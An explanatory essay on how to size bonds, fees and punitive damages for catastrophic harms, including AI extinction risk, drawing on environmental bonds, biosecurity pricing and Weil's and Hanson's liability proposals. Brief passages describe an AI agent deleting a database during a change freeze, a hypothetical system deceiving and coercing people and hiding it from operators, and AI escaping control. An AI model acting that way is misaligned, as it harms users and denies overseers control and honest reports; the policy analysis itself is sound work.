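# Putting a Dollar Figure on Civilization-Scale Harm When Sizing Bonds

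## Bonds, harm and the price of a life

A bond that deters harm is money or another asset that a party deposits in advance and forfeits if it causes a specified harm or breaks a specified rule. It differs from the bonds that governments and companies sell to borrow money. Software engineers who build such schemes usually call the deposit a stake, and a lender would call it collateral. The deposit gives its owner a reason to be careful. If the harm happens anyway, the deposit is available to compensate victims, even if the owner has no other money to pay a court judgment.

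Deciding how large a deposit should be is routine for a rental car or a leased flat. It is harder when the possible harm is the death of a million people, or of everyone, as in proposals to make developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) answer financially for the risks they create. The usual methods of valuing harm then give sums in the trillions or quadrillions of dollars (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), which is more than anyone could deposit.

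### How a bond works

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computer systems with little supervision, sometimes cause damage. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a period when no changes were allowed. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a bond for such accidents in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. Before an agent touches a customer's database, its operator registers a contract that specifies which tables the agent may alter, how to undo a mistaken deletion, which losses count, and how to compute the payout from the rows lost and the minutes of downtime. Each claim pays at most $1,000. The operator then deposits $10,000 in a vault, a blockchain program that neither the operator nor the customer can open alone.

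Suppose the agent deletes too much. A signed record captures the state of the database before and after the deletion, and the operator's software tries to restore the missing rows from a backup. Only the rows it can't recover become a claim. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it within a fixed period by putting up their own deposit. If nobody does, the vault pays the customer. If the evidence is incomplete, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

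The $10,000 bond is ten times the cap because several claims may be open at once. In simulated bursts of failures, it covered eight simultaneous claims in full but ran short at sixteen. In the simulated database accidents, the scheme left about half as much harm uncompensated as a system that relied on permissions and backups alone. Much of the remaining harm was loss above the cap, which the bond isn't meant to cover.

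The exclusions in Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme are more telling for larger harms. The scheme excludes leaks of private data, irreversible transfers and effects in the physical world, whatever cap the contract sets, because nobody can credibly measure those losses beforehand. Such actions need a human's approval instead. A disaster that kills people is among the excluded harms.

The deposit can be something other than cash, such as computing time, a public track record or payment held back until someone has checked the work (*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, 2026). The loss can also extend beyond the software to a person. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a design for markets of AI agents with many different owners, in which every agent can be traced to a responsible human and sanctions reach that person.

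### Sizing by gain and sizing by harm

One way to size a bond is to make it large enough that cheating doesn't pay on average. Suppose cheating brings a guaranteed gain G, and the cheat loses the bond B only if caught, which happens with probability q. The expected loss is q × B, so the bond has to be at least G ÷ q. For example, a fraud worth $1,000 with a one-in-four chance of discovery requires a bond of at least $4,000.

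Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, worked out a version of this rule for AI agents that handle other people's money and can return under a new name after stealing it. Let θ be the share of the money that the agent could take, f the share it would earn as an honest fee, and a the cost of keeping one dollar of stake locked up. Ignoring the cost of starting over and the effort of honest work, theft is no longer more profitable than one period of honest work once the stake exceeds a share (θ − f) ÷ (1 − a) of the money handled. An agent that could take half the money, earns a 5 percent fee and pays 2 cents to tie up each dollar would need to post about 46 cents for every dollar it handles. The formula doesn't include a probability of capture because in the model the agent loses its stake after every theft. It includes a because honest agents have to lock up money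 too, so a larger stake also makes honest work more expensive. A thief would usually lose future business as well, and where that loss is large, a smaller stake is enough.

The other way to size a bond is by the victims' losses rather than the offender's gains. The bond equals the harm or, if offenders sometimes escape, the harm divided by the chance of being caught. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains why. A party that can prevent accidents will spend on precautions until the next dollar spent saves it less than a dollar in expected payments. If its payment for an accident equals the harm, society as a whole would make the same calculation.

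Suppose an explosion at a factory would do $1 million of damage, and a $5,000 valve would cut the chance of one from 2 percent to 1 percent. The valve would prevent $10,000 of damage on average, so it is worth buying. An owner who would have to pay for all the damage would buy it, but an owner who stands to lose only $100,000 would not, because it would save that owner only $1,000 on average.

If gains and harms were measured perfectly, the gain rule and the harm rule would both stop an act that does more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, found that the two rules perform very differently when courts setting damages make errors. Suppose an act brings in $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950. Under the gain rule the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Under the harm rule, even a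 poor estimate of a $200,000 harm will far exceed the $1,000 gain. In their numerical example, gains and harms are spread evenly between $1 and $100. With errors of at most a dollar in each direction, society loses 32 percent of the attainable benefit under the gain rule and less than 1 percent under the harm rule. When the error in harm grows to $25, the loss under the harm rule rises only to 4 percent.

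They add a case in which an act yields $100 and has a 50 percent chance of causing $500 of harm. A penalty equal to the gain, collected only when the harm occurs, costs the offender $50 on average and so does not deter the act. Dividing the gain by the probability of harm gives a $200 penalty, which removes the expected profit, but only if the probability is right. Another advantage of the harm rule is that it allows acts whose benefits exceed their harm.

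Polinsky and Shavell concede, though, that when penalties are costly to impose, a penalty equal to the gain plus a safety margin might work better than one equal to the full harm under a negligence rule, where only careless parties pay. Their comparison also assumes that offenders can pay any penalty, and limits on ability to pay matter a great deal in catastrophes. Under the gain rule, a company that would make $10 billion by skipping a safety test, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, needs a $100 billion bond. That sum is enormous but still tied to the company's own business. Under the harm rule, the bond depends on how many people the skipped test could kill and the dollar value assigned to each death, whatever the size of the company's business.

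### From small risks to a dollar figure

Government economists convert deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard example. In it, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

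The figure in the example is a rate, like a price per gallon, which people reveal when they trade small amounts of money against small amounts of risk. The EPA says it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. The agency has proposed replacing the name "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the old name suggests a price on a person's life.

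The rate is also meant for small risks. EPA regulations typically lower a person's yearly chance of death by at most 1 in 1,000, and *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives 1 in 10,000 as a typical change. Applied to certain death, the same rate implies that each person in the example would pay $10 million, which hardly any of them could raise. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, an analysis of COVID-19 policy, dealt with changes in risk of nearly 1 in 100 within a year. It adjusted the VSL on the ground that each further cut in risk is worth less than the one before. Economists dispute how far the rate can be applied to larger risks, and a harm that threatens everyone is the most extreme case.

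Multiplying the value of one life by the number of people is still an easy way to get a common yardstick for catastrophic harm. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, a proposal for using fines to deter dangerous AI development, notes that US agencies use values between about $7 million and $14 million per life. It chooses $10 million as a round number and multiplies it by the 8.2 billion people alive in April 2025 to get a reference figure of $82 quadrillion.

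For scale, the table compares these amounts with world economic output, which the IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* projects at $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates.

| Deaths | Value at $10 million each | World output of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | about 42 minutes |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | about 29 days |
| 8.2 billion (everyone alive) | $82 quadrillion | about 650 years |

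The choice of year makes little difference. The IMF figure for 2025 is $118.2 trillion, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which uses World Bank data, gives $118.4 trillion. By either figure, the reference sum, which counts only people now alive, equals a little under 700 years of world output. Above about 12.6 million deaths, or roughly one person in 650, the value of the deaths would exceed a year of world output, and so would a bond for the whole harm.

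### What a bond for a catastrophe could be

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the reference sum has an expected harm of $82 billion, and a 1 percent chance has an expected harm of $820 trillion.

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it may owe, so damages beyond its wealth do not affect what it does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

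The same thing happens with large firms. Shavell's other case is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. One remedy is to make such a party show, before it starts, that it has money to lose, and a bond is the most direct way to do this. But as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, this can shut out parties with few assets whose activity would have been worth allowing. If the harm is $82 quadrillion, every party has few assets by comparison, including insurers, companies and governments.

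Extinction Bounties calls its own figures far too large to impose on a person or even a company, so it falls back on something closer to the gain rule. It argues that a talented programmer with many other career options would not risk a $1 million fine to do forbidden AI work, especially if the fine could be imposed again for each day of work. That may be right about individuals choosing a career, but the argument is harder to apply to a company with billions in revenue at stake.

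There are four main views on how large a bond for civilization-scale harm should be. A full-value bond equals the whole possible harm, so an activity that might kill everyone requires $82 quadrillion, however small the chance. An expected-harm bond multiplies that figure by the probability, which gives $82 billion at one in a million. A capped bond is limited to what a private party can post, with industry-wide pools covering the next layer of losses and a government backstop covering the rest. The fourth view is that nobody should put a price on this kind of harm, and that no deposit should buy permission to risk it.

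Sizing a bond to match the harm requires putting a dollar figure on it, and people disagree about how to calculate that figure. They dispute whether to value a whole population's lives at a rate derived from small risks or to measure lost economic output instead, how much to discount losses far in the future, and whether to count people not yet born. The size of a capped bond depends more on how much insurers, companies and governments could pay after a disaster without failing. The expected-harm bond also requires a probability, and it is unclear whether anyone can know the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe well enough to multiply the harm by it.

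## The case for a bond equal to the whole harm

Some economists think anyone who might destroy something should first show that they can pay for it. A company whose oil well could ruin a $50 billion fishery would deposit $50 billion. If it deposits less, the public carries the rest of the risk without compensation, and the company will take chances it would refuse if all the money at stake were its own. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) describes this arrangement as a hidden subsidy from society to those who profit from environmental damage.

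With a full-value bond, the regulator also doesn't need to know how likely the harm is. A company that stands to lose the full value of the damage can judge the odds from its own knowledge of the plant. Like the factory owner who buys the valve, it will take every precaution whose benefit to society justifies the cost.

### The environmental assurance bond

The idea grew out of the refundable deposit on glass bottles. In 1971 the economist Robert Solow recommended a fee on materials equal to the damage they would do if someone disposed of them in the most harmful way possible. In *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, Perrings (1989) extended the idea to new technologies whose effects nobody has yet been able to observe.

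In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) propose that a firm pay direct charges for the damage it is known to cause and also post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the "largest potential future environmental damages". The bond earns interest in an escrow account. The firm gets it back, with part of the interest, only if it can prove that the suspected damage has not occurred or will not occur. If the damage does occur, the money pays for repairs and compensates the injured. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, whereas ordinary liability law requires victims to prove their losses afterwards. The environmental authority can also raise or lower the bond as estimates of the worst case change, according to the European Environment Agency's *Protecting early warners and late victims*, which quotes the 1990 paper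 at length.

Perrings would base the bond on the worst case rather than the average, because an unprecedented activity has no statistical record from which to calculate an average. He counts the familiar parts of an activity at their expected harm and the unfamiliar parts at their "focus loss", roughly the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise the people making the decision. In his example, the Chernobyl accident may not have changed the calculated probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it made one much harder to disbelieve in. The bond includes the focus loss in full, whatever its probability.

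The bond is also meant to pay for research. In Perrings's model, a firm's yearly cost is the interest rate times the size of the bond, so the firm saves money if a study persuades the authority to shrink the bond. At 4 percent, a cut from $500 million to $300 million saves the firm $8 million a year. Perrings expects research funded by firms to understate the dangers, but interest on the bond would also give the authority its own research budget, which would be largest where the feared damage was worst.

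Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested the scheme in a computer game. Volunteers ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first they paid for environmental damage after it happened, and the amount varied at random to mimic the uncertainty of detection and lawsuits. At some point between year 20 and year 40, the game switched to an assurance bond, with yearly refunds when damage was below the estimate. Players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. Because the bond always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

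### Where the worst case can be paid

Mining is the best-known use of such bonds. A mine leaves behind pits, waste rock and sometimes poisoned water, and a company that has finished digging has little reason to pay for cleaning them up. Since 1977, US law has required coal-mining companies to submit a site restoration plan and post a reclamation bond before they start.

The rule suits mines because an engineer can estimate the cost of the worst case. *A Practical Guidance on Financial Provision for Environmental Liabilities*, from IMPEL, a network of European environmental regulators, bases the calculation for known restoration costs on the maximum potential liability. It adds that the sum should cover the price of hiring someone else to finish the job, in case the owner walks away. The damage is mostly local, an inspector can check the repairs, and a profitable mine can usually afford the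 cost. Regulators can also use the bond to reward good practice. In 2017, EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* proposed adjusting the amount for metal and other hardrock mines that used safer methods.

James Boyd reviewed US rules that make polluters show they can pay, and found that the rules significantly improve deterrence and the recovery of cleanup costs. The failures have mostly come from bonds that were too small. Kysar (2010) describes one in *Ecologic*, the Summitville mine in Colorado, where cyanide used to extract metal contaminated the water. The cleanup cost more than $150 million, but the bond was about $5 million, and the mine's owner and its parent company both filed for bankruptcy. Indonesia set its bonds for loggers at a fraction of the cost of replanting, and many loggers forfeited the money rather than replant. Kysar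 blames regulators who were unwilling to demand enough. This record supports setting bonds equal to the whole harm, at least for harms in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Costanza and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a much larger accident, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. As the European Environment Agency summarises their argument, a scientific panel might have set BP's bond at $50 billion before drilling began. The law at the time limited liability to $50 million, and the rig lacked an acoustic shut-off device that cost $500,000. Under a $50 billion bond, that device would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of disaster by 1 in 100,000, but under the $50 million limit it would have to lower the chance by 1 in 100.

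BP could perhaps have posted a $50 billion bond, since its market value before the spill was $189 billion. But Costanza and his colleagues chose that figure from a range of damages that ran from $34 billion to $670 billion, and a bond at the top of the range would have been more than three times BP's market value. Even for an oil spill, then, the choice of worst case can determine whether a company can post the bond or is effectively barred from drilling.

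### A fine for risking extinction

When the harm is human extinction, an assurance bond adds no deterrent beyond the threat of dying, because its owner would lose the money only after everyone had died. Extinction Bounties therefore proposes to penalise the dangerous work itself, while there are still courts to collect the money. It borrows the economist Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounty, in which the first person to expose a violation collects the offender's fine as a reward. People who could not afford the fine buy insurance against it, and an insurer watches its customers closely because it would have to pay the fine.

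When offenders sometimes escape, the harm rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. At a 10 percent chance, the reference sum of $82 quadrillion becomes a fine of $820 quadrillion, or about 6,500 years of world output. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* remarks that a fine of all the money in the world might seem lenient compared with the probable end of the human race.

The $820 quadrillion figure assumes extinction is certain. A bond can equal that full amount however unlikely the disaster is, because its owner forfeits it only if the disaster happens. But offenders pay a fine for the dangerous work whenever someone catches them, including the many times when nothing would have gone wrong. If the work has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, a fine equal to the whole harm therefore overcharges them by a factor of a million. Hanson's formula, as Extinction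 Bounties presents it, avoids this by starting from the expected harm, which at one in a million gives a fine of $820 billion.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem of size, because an insurer couldn't pay the largest fines either. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would cover honest customers, price out reckless ones and so become private regulators. That is plausible for fines an insurer can pay. But an insurer facing a claim for $820 quadrillion would be bankrupt long before it had paid a thousandth of it, so it would set premiums and inspect customers based on its own assets rather than the size of the fine.

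### When nobody can post the bond

People who favour full-value bonds argue that if nobody can afford to cover an activity's worst case, it should not go ahead. The European Environment Agency calls this "no bond, no market". Costanza and Cornwell answer the objection that bonds would favour large businesses by saying this is the desired effect, because a business that can't bear the cost shouldn't pass it to the public. Small firms could band together to post a bond or switch to less dangerous work. The economist V. Kerry Smith, quoted in *Bonding out* (2012), argues that if the risks of an oil pipeline are as manageable as its promoters believe, the promoters should have no trouble raising the money, even if a bond of about $11 billion roughly doubles the cost of building it.

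Most bonds would come from a surety, a company that guarantees payment in return for a fee. Kysar argues that if no surety will offer a guarantee at a price the industry can afford, that is powerful evidence that the possible harms are large compared with the benefits. This would often be true for a pipeline or a chemical plant, because companies that could pay for the worst case would have looked at the risk and declined it.

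But sureties refuse for other reasons too. *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* devotes a section to the limited supply of surety bonds for ordinary mines and wells. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, count a shortage of ready money among the main limits on bonding. When the bond is $82 quadrillion, a refusal is no evidence of how risky the applicant is. Ignoring overheads, a fair fee for guaranteeing that sum against a one-in-a-billion risk is $82 million, which many companies could pay. At one in ten, the fair fee is $8.2 quadrillion. Sureties would refuse both applicants because no surety could honour the guarantee.

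A bond equal to the whole harm also removes the reward for care, unless a developer can prove that the worst case has shrunk to something affordable. In Perrings's model, the largest bond a project can bear is its yearly profit, after a normal return on capital, divided by the yearly cost of each dollar of bond. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual surety fee at 1 to 5 percent of the bond. At 1 percent, a project that clears $10 billion a year could carry a bond of up to $1 trillion, the value of 100,000 lives at $10 million each. The reference sum would cost $820 trillion a year, about six and a half times world output. A developer who cuts the risk of extinction from one in ten to one in a billion would still owe that fee, because the worst case is unchanged. Halving the possible deaths to 4.1 billion would still leave the bond thousands of times too large. In both cases, the developer would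 have paid for safety research and still be unable to proceed.

A defender can reply that the bond was never meant to cover every imaginable disaster. Perrings counts only losses that would not greatly surprise the people deciding, and Kysar requires the worst case to pass some threshold of plausibility. A one-in-a-billion risk might fail both tests. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the threshold far more important than the bond. A project with a risk just above the threshold would need a bond of $82 quadrillion, while a slightly safer one would need none for extinction. The authority would also have to judge how likely an unprecedented disaster is, a judgment the full-value bond was supposed to make unnecessary.

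For any project above the threshold, the bond amounts to a ban. Kysar recommends bonds as a compromise because, unlike the strictest forms of precaution, they let a useful activity proceed while its dangers are still uncertain. A bond that nobody can pay gives up that advantage. It also lets an agency ban an activity without a vote, by calculating an $82 quadrillion deposit, whereas a legislature would have to name the activity, hear from the people affected and decide whether to allow exceptions. Extinction Bounties argues more openly for prohibition, since it would make it a crime to put humanity at even slight risk for the sake of a science project. But if prohibition is the aim, the larger sum is unnecessary by the paper's own argument that repeated $1 million fines would drive researchers into other jobs.

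The cost of such a ban depends on what it stops. Suppose a line of medical research would save 10,000 lives but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $100 billion and the expected harm is $82 million, yet a bond for the whole harm would block the research. The European Environment Agency concedes that assurance bonds might overburden new technologies, and suggests smaller bonds for small enterprises whose risks are unlikely and fairly well contained. That suggestion makes the size of a bond depend partly on the probability of the harm.

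## The case for a bond equal to the expected harm

A full-value bond would block the $100 billion medical research, but a sponsor might well pay the research's expected harm of $82 million. Under the expected-harm rule, an authority charges that sum in advance, whether or not harm ever occurs.

Unlike a full-value bond, the charge gives the developer a financial reason to reduce the risk. A developer that owes $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would save $41 billion by halving that chance, so it would pay for any safety work that halved it for less than $41 billion. The authority must know the size of the risk, but it can let the developer find the cheapest way to reduce it.

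The table applies the rule to the reference sum of $82 quadrillion.

| Chance of extinction | Charge | Charge per person alive | World output of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $82 million | 1 cent | about 20 seconds |
| 1 in a million | $82 billion | $10 | about 6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 | about 24 days |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion | $100,000 | about 6.5 years |

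A company could conceivably pay the first two charges. But even $1 trillion would cover an extinction risk of only about 1 in 82,000, so weighting by probability makes the bond affordable only when the risk is small. For someone who puts the chance of extinction from an AI system at 1 percent, the rule amounts to a ban, just as a full-value bond does. Smaller disasters require smaller bonds, and a 1 percent chance of killing a million people would require $100 billion.

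### A fee or a deposit

A developer could pay the expected harm as a fee, which the authority keeps and spends, or as a deposit, which the developer gets back if the harm never occurs. Suppose a developer deposits $82 billion, the expected harm from a one-in-a-million risk that lasts a year. Its average loss from forfeiture is a millionth of that, or $82,000. Tying up the money for the year at 4 percent interest costs another $3.3 billion. The developer therefore bears about 4 percent of the expected harm, whereas it would bear all of it under a fee.

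The expected harm is therefore the right size for a fee, but the right size for a refundable bond depends on what makes the owner lose it. If the owner has probability q of forfeiting it, the bond should equal the expected harm divided by q, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. If only the catastrophe triggers forfeiture, q is one in a million and the bond is the full $82 quadrillion again. If the trigger is a lesser accident with a one-in-ten chance, the bond is $820 billion. If forfeiture is certain, the bond is a fee of $82 billion.

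The bond can be smaller if the developer forfeits it after a lesser accident, but this works only if the developer can't avoid that accident without also reducing the risk of the catastrophe. Once the developer has paid a fee, skipping a safety check adds no further charge unless the authority notices and raises the fee, whereas a developer who has posted a deposit can still lose it.

### Charging laboratories for the risk of a pandemic

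Biosecurity researchers worked out a version of this fee for laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. In 2012, several groups reported producing strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. The US government paused new funding for such experiments in 2014.

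Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the expected deaths from one laboratory doing such research for a year. High-containment laboratories in the United States had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, so the chance of a pandemic was 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and the new strain might kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. The result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

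The paper gives the toll of such a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but its inputs imply about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Undark, a science magazine, reports the range as 20 million to 1.6 billion. The lower figure of 2,000 expected deaths is consistent with these higher ranges.

At $10 million per life, the charge would be $20 billion to $14 trillion a year for a single laboratory, and no research grant could cover even the lower figure. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the H5N1 experiments, used the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. He concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the charge would be about $420,000 a year.

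Estimates by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which assessed the research for the US government, fell between those figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites the firm's estimates of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic, and of 4 million to 80 million deaths if an ordinary flu virus escaped. These imply a charge of $800 million to $800 billion a year for all such research in the country. The rule gives a usable price only if people already roughly agree on the probability.

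Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, proposed adding the charge to the cost of each research project. Gryphon Scientific had quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits of the research only in words. Grant reviewers already weigh vague scientific benefits against definite costs, so the proposal would leave the benefits to their judgment and include expected damage in the cost. A $1 million project with $5 million of expected damage would compete for funding as a $6 million project. A laboratory that found a safer method would look cheaper to reviewers. The government would raise research budgets to match the charge, so that money moved towards safer work without reducing the total available for research.

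*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) offers two ways to price the risk that a laboratory's research poses to the public. The laboratory could buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would estimate the risk. Or a public body could commission an assessment, convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, and collect a fee for the agencies that would have to deal with a disaster. The fee also covers harms that nobody can trace to one laboratory. The paper cites a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that began with badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the losses.

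A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Farquhar and his colleagues would therefore cap the liability, so the charge would not cover the full expected harm from the worst outcomes.

It is also unclear how laboratories would respond. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* that little is known about whether liability changes behaviour in this field.

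### Paying people to accept the risk

The AI researcher Nate Soares proposes that AI developers pay the people they endanger. Insurers would sell ordinary insurance against human extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to claim. Under Soares's "apocalypse insurance", developers would therefore pay everyone in advance for exposing them to the risk. He compares them to aircraft operators, who impose a tiny risk on the people they fly over and could in principle pay them for it.

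At the rate behind the reference sum, each person would receive $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which many people might accept. For a 1 percent chance, each person would receive $100,000, and many would refuse, since the rate is based on much smaller risks. Some would refuse any sum. If the developer needs everyone's consent, one refusal stops the project. Otherwise, the payment compensates people for a risk that someone else has decided to impose.

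Soares would also let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their technology creates. That makes larger bills affordable but weakens the deterrent. A developer that expects to make humanity enormously rich could settle its bill by promising everyone a slightly larger share, without spending money now or making its system safer. Soares doesn't expect governments to adopt the scheme and favours an international shutdown of advanced AI development. He uses the idea to argue that imposing such a risk without payment is a form of theft.

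### Charging for near misses

Any fee collected in advance requires someone to measure the risk of each AI system before its release. The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that anyone can yet do this. He contrasts AI with climate change in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because every ton does about the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil instead proposes waiting until a system causes a small harm that could have been much worse, and then charging the developer for the larger harm it risked.

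The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation for the victim's actual injury. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that must recruit volunteers for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. One hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives $20 million in punitive damages.

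When injuries differ, Weil divides the money with a formula:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected non-compensable harm from the developer's conduct. Harm is non-compensable when nobody could ever collect damages for it, because it exceeds all available funds or leaves no court or claimant.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, the harm that this person actually suffered.
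- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, so N is $82 billion. A plaintiff has lost $1 million of the $10 million in total compensable harm, and the plaintiff's elasticity equals the average. The formula gives $82 billion × (1 ÷ 10) × 1, so the developer owes this plaintiff $8.2 billion in punitive damages on top of the $1 million. Weil suggests plaintiffs needn't receive all of the punitive damages, since the damages are meant to deter developers.

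Weighting by elasticity sends more money to the incidents that have most in common with the catastrophe. Suppose there are only two plaintiffs, each with a $5 million injury, and their elasticities are 1 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the first receives about $68 billion and the second about $14 billion. The total is still $82 billion.

N is the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer decided to train or release the system. The jury may learn from how the system failed, but it doesn't treat the risk as larger merely because something went wrong, or as zero because the catastrophe didn't happen.

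N also leaves out any harm that the developer or its insurer could pay for. A developer whose system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 billion accident already faces $50 million in expected liability, because the victims could sue. Including the accident in N would charge the developer for it twice. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies are around $10 billion, though his paper put the threshold at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by buying more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

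But the punitive damages have to be collectable too. A $10 billion policy would cover the expected harm of an extinction risk no higher than about 1 in 8 million. Weil concedes that a 50 percent chance of an existential catastrophe would produce an award too large to collect, and mentions 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million as risks that courts might find. At the reference sum, the first two would mean awards of $820 trillion and $82 trillion, so awards become too large to collect at risks far below 50 percent.

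The developer also pays only if a near miss happens. If the drug-trial system had a one-in-ten chance of failing and prompting a lawsuit, the developer's expected payment at release was $200 million for a $2 billion risk. As with a bond that has a lesser trigger, dividing the $2 billion by the chance of the trigger corrects this, raising the damages to $20 billion. Weil's formula makes this correction automatically if CT is the compensable harm expected before release. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million incident makes CT $1 million, so the plaintiffs' actual injuries total ten times CT and their punitive damages total ten times N. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has already done, which removes the correction, so developers would pay too little whenever near misses are unlikely.

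### Hanson's simpler formula

Robin Hanson, who devised the fine-insured bounty, had already suggested charging for near misses in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there would probably be many similar failures that stopped short, and that heavy damages for those would also make developers guard against the worst case. The damages are

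D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N, which has nothing to do with Weil's N, is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, out of eight: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, large changes in the system's values, a struggle with its owners for control, and theft of other people's property.

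Hanson does not set values for M and F. If M and H are each $10 million and F is 3, each warning sign triples the damages, from $20 million with no signs to $1.6 billion with four and $131 billion with all eight.

Hanson deliberately leaves probability out of the formula so that people can accept the policy whether they think extinction is likely or almost impossible. A jury only has to count the signs, but the damages then match the expected harm only by luck. For damages from the same accident to equal $82 billion, F would have to be about 2.8 if all eight signs were present and about 5.3 if only five were. Choosing F means deciding how much risk the signs indicate, so legislators would have to argue about probability instead of juries.

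Weil told Filan that the formula is fairly arbitrary, that it gives every sign the same weight, and that many of the signs are matters of degree. A jury would still need discretion to decide whether a system was partly self-improving. But he would welcome a simple formula that came close to his own, and thinks a legislature could require juries to use it.

### Problems in court and inside companies

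Weil's scheme faces large legal obstacles. US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional guarantee of due process makes them reluctant to set punitive damages at a high multiple of compensation. The scheme would need a multiple of 200 in the drug-trial case and 8,200 in the $82 billion case. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a change across all of tort law, the law of civil injuries.

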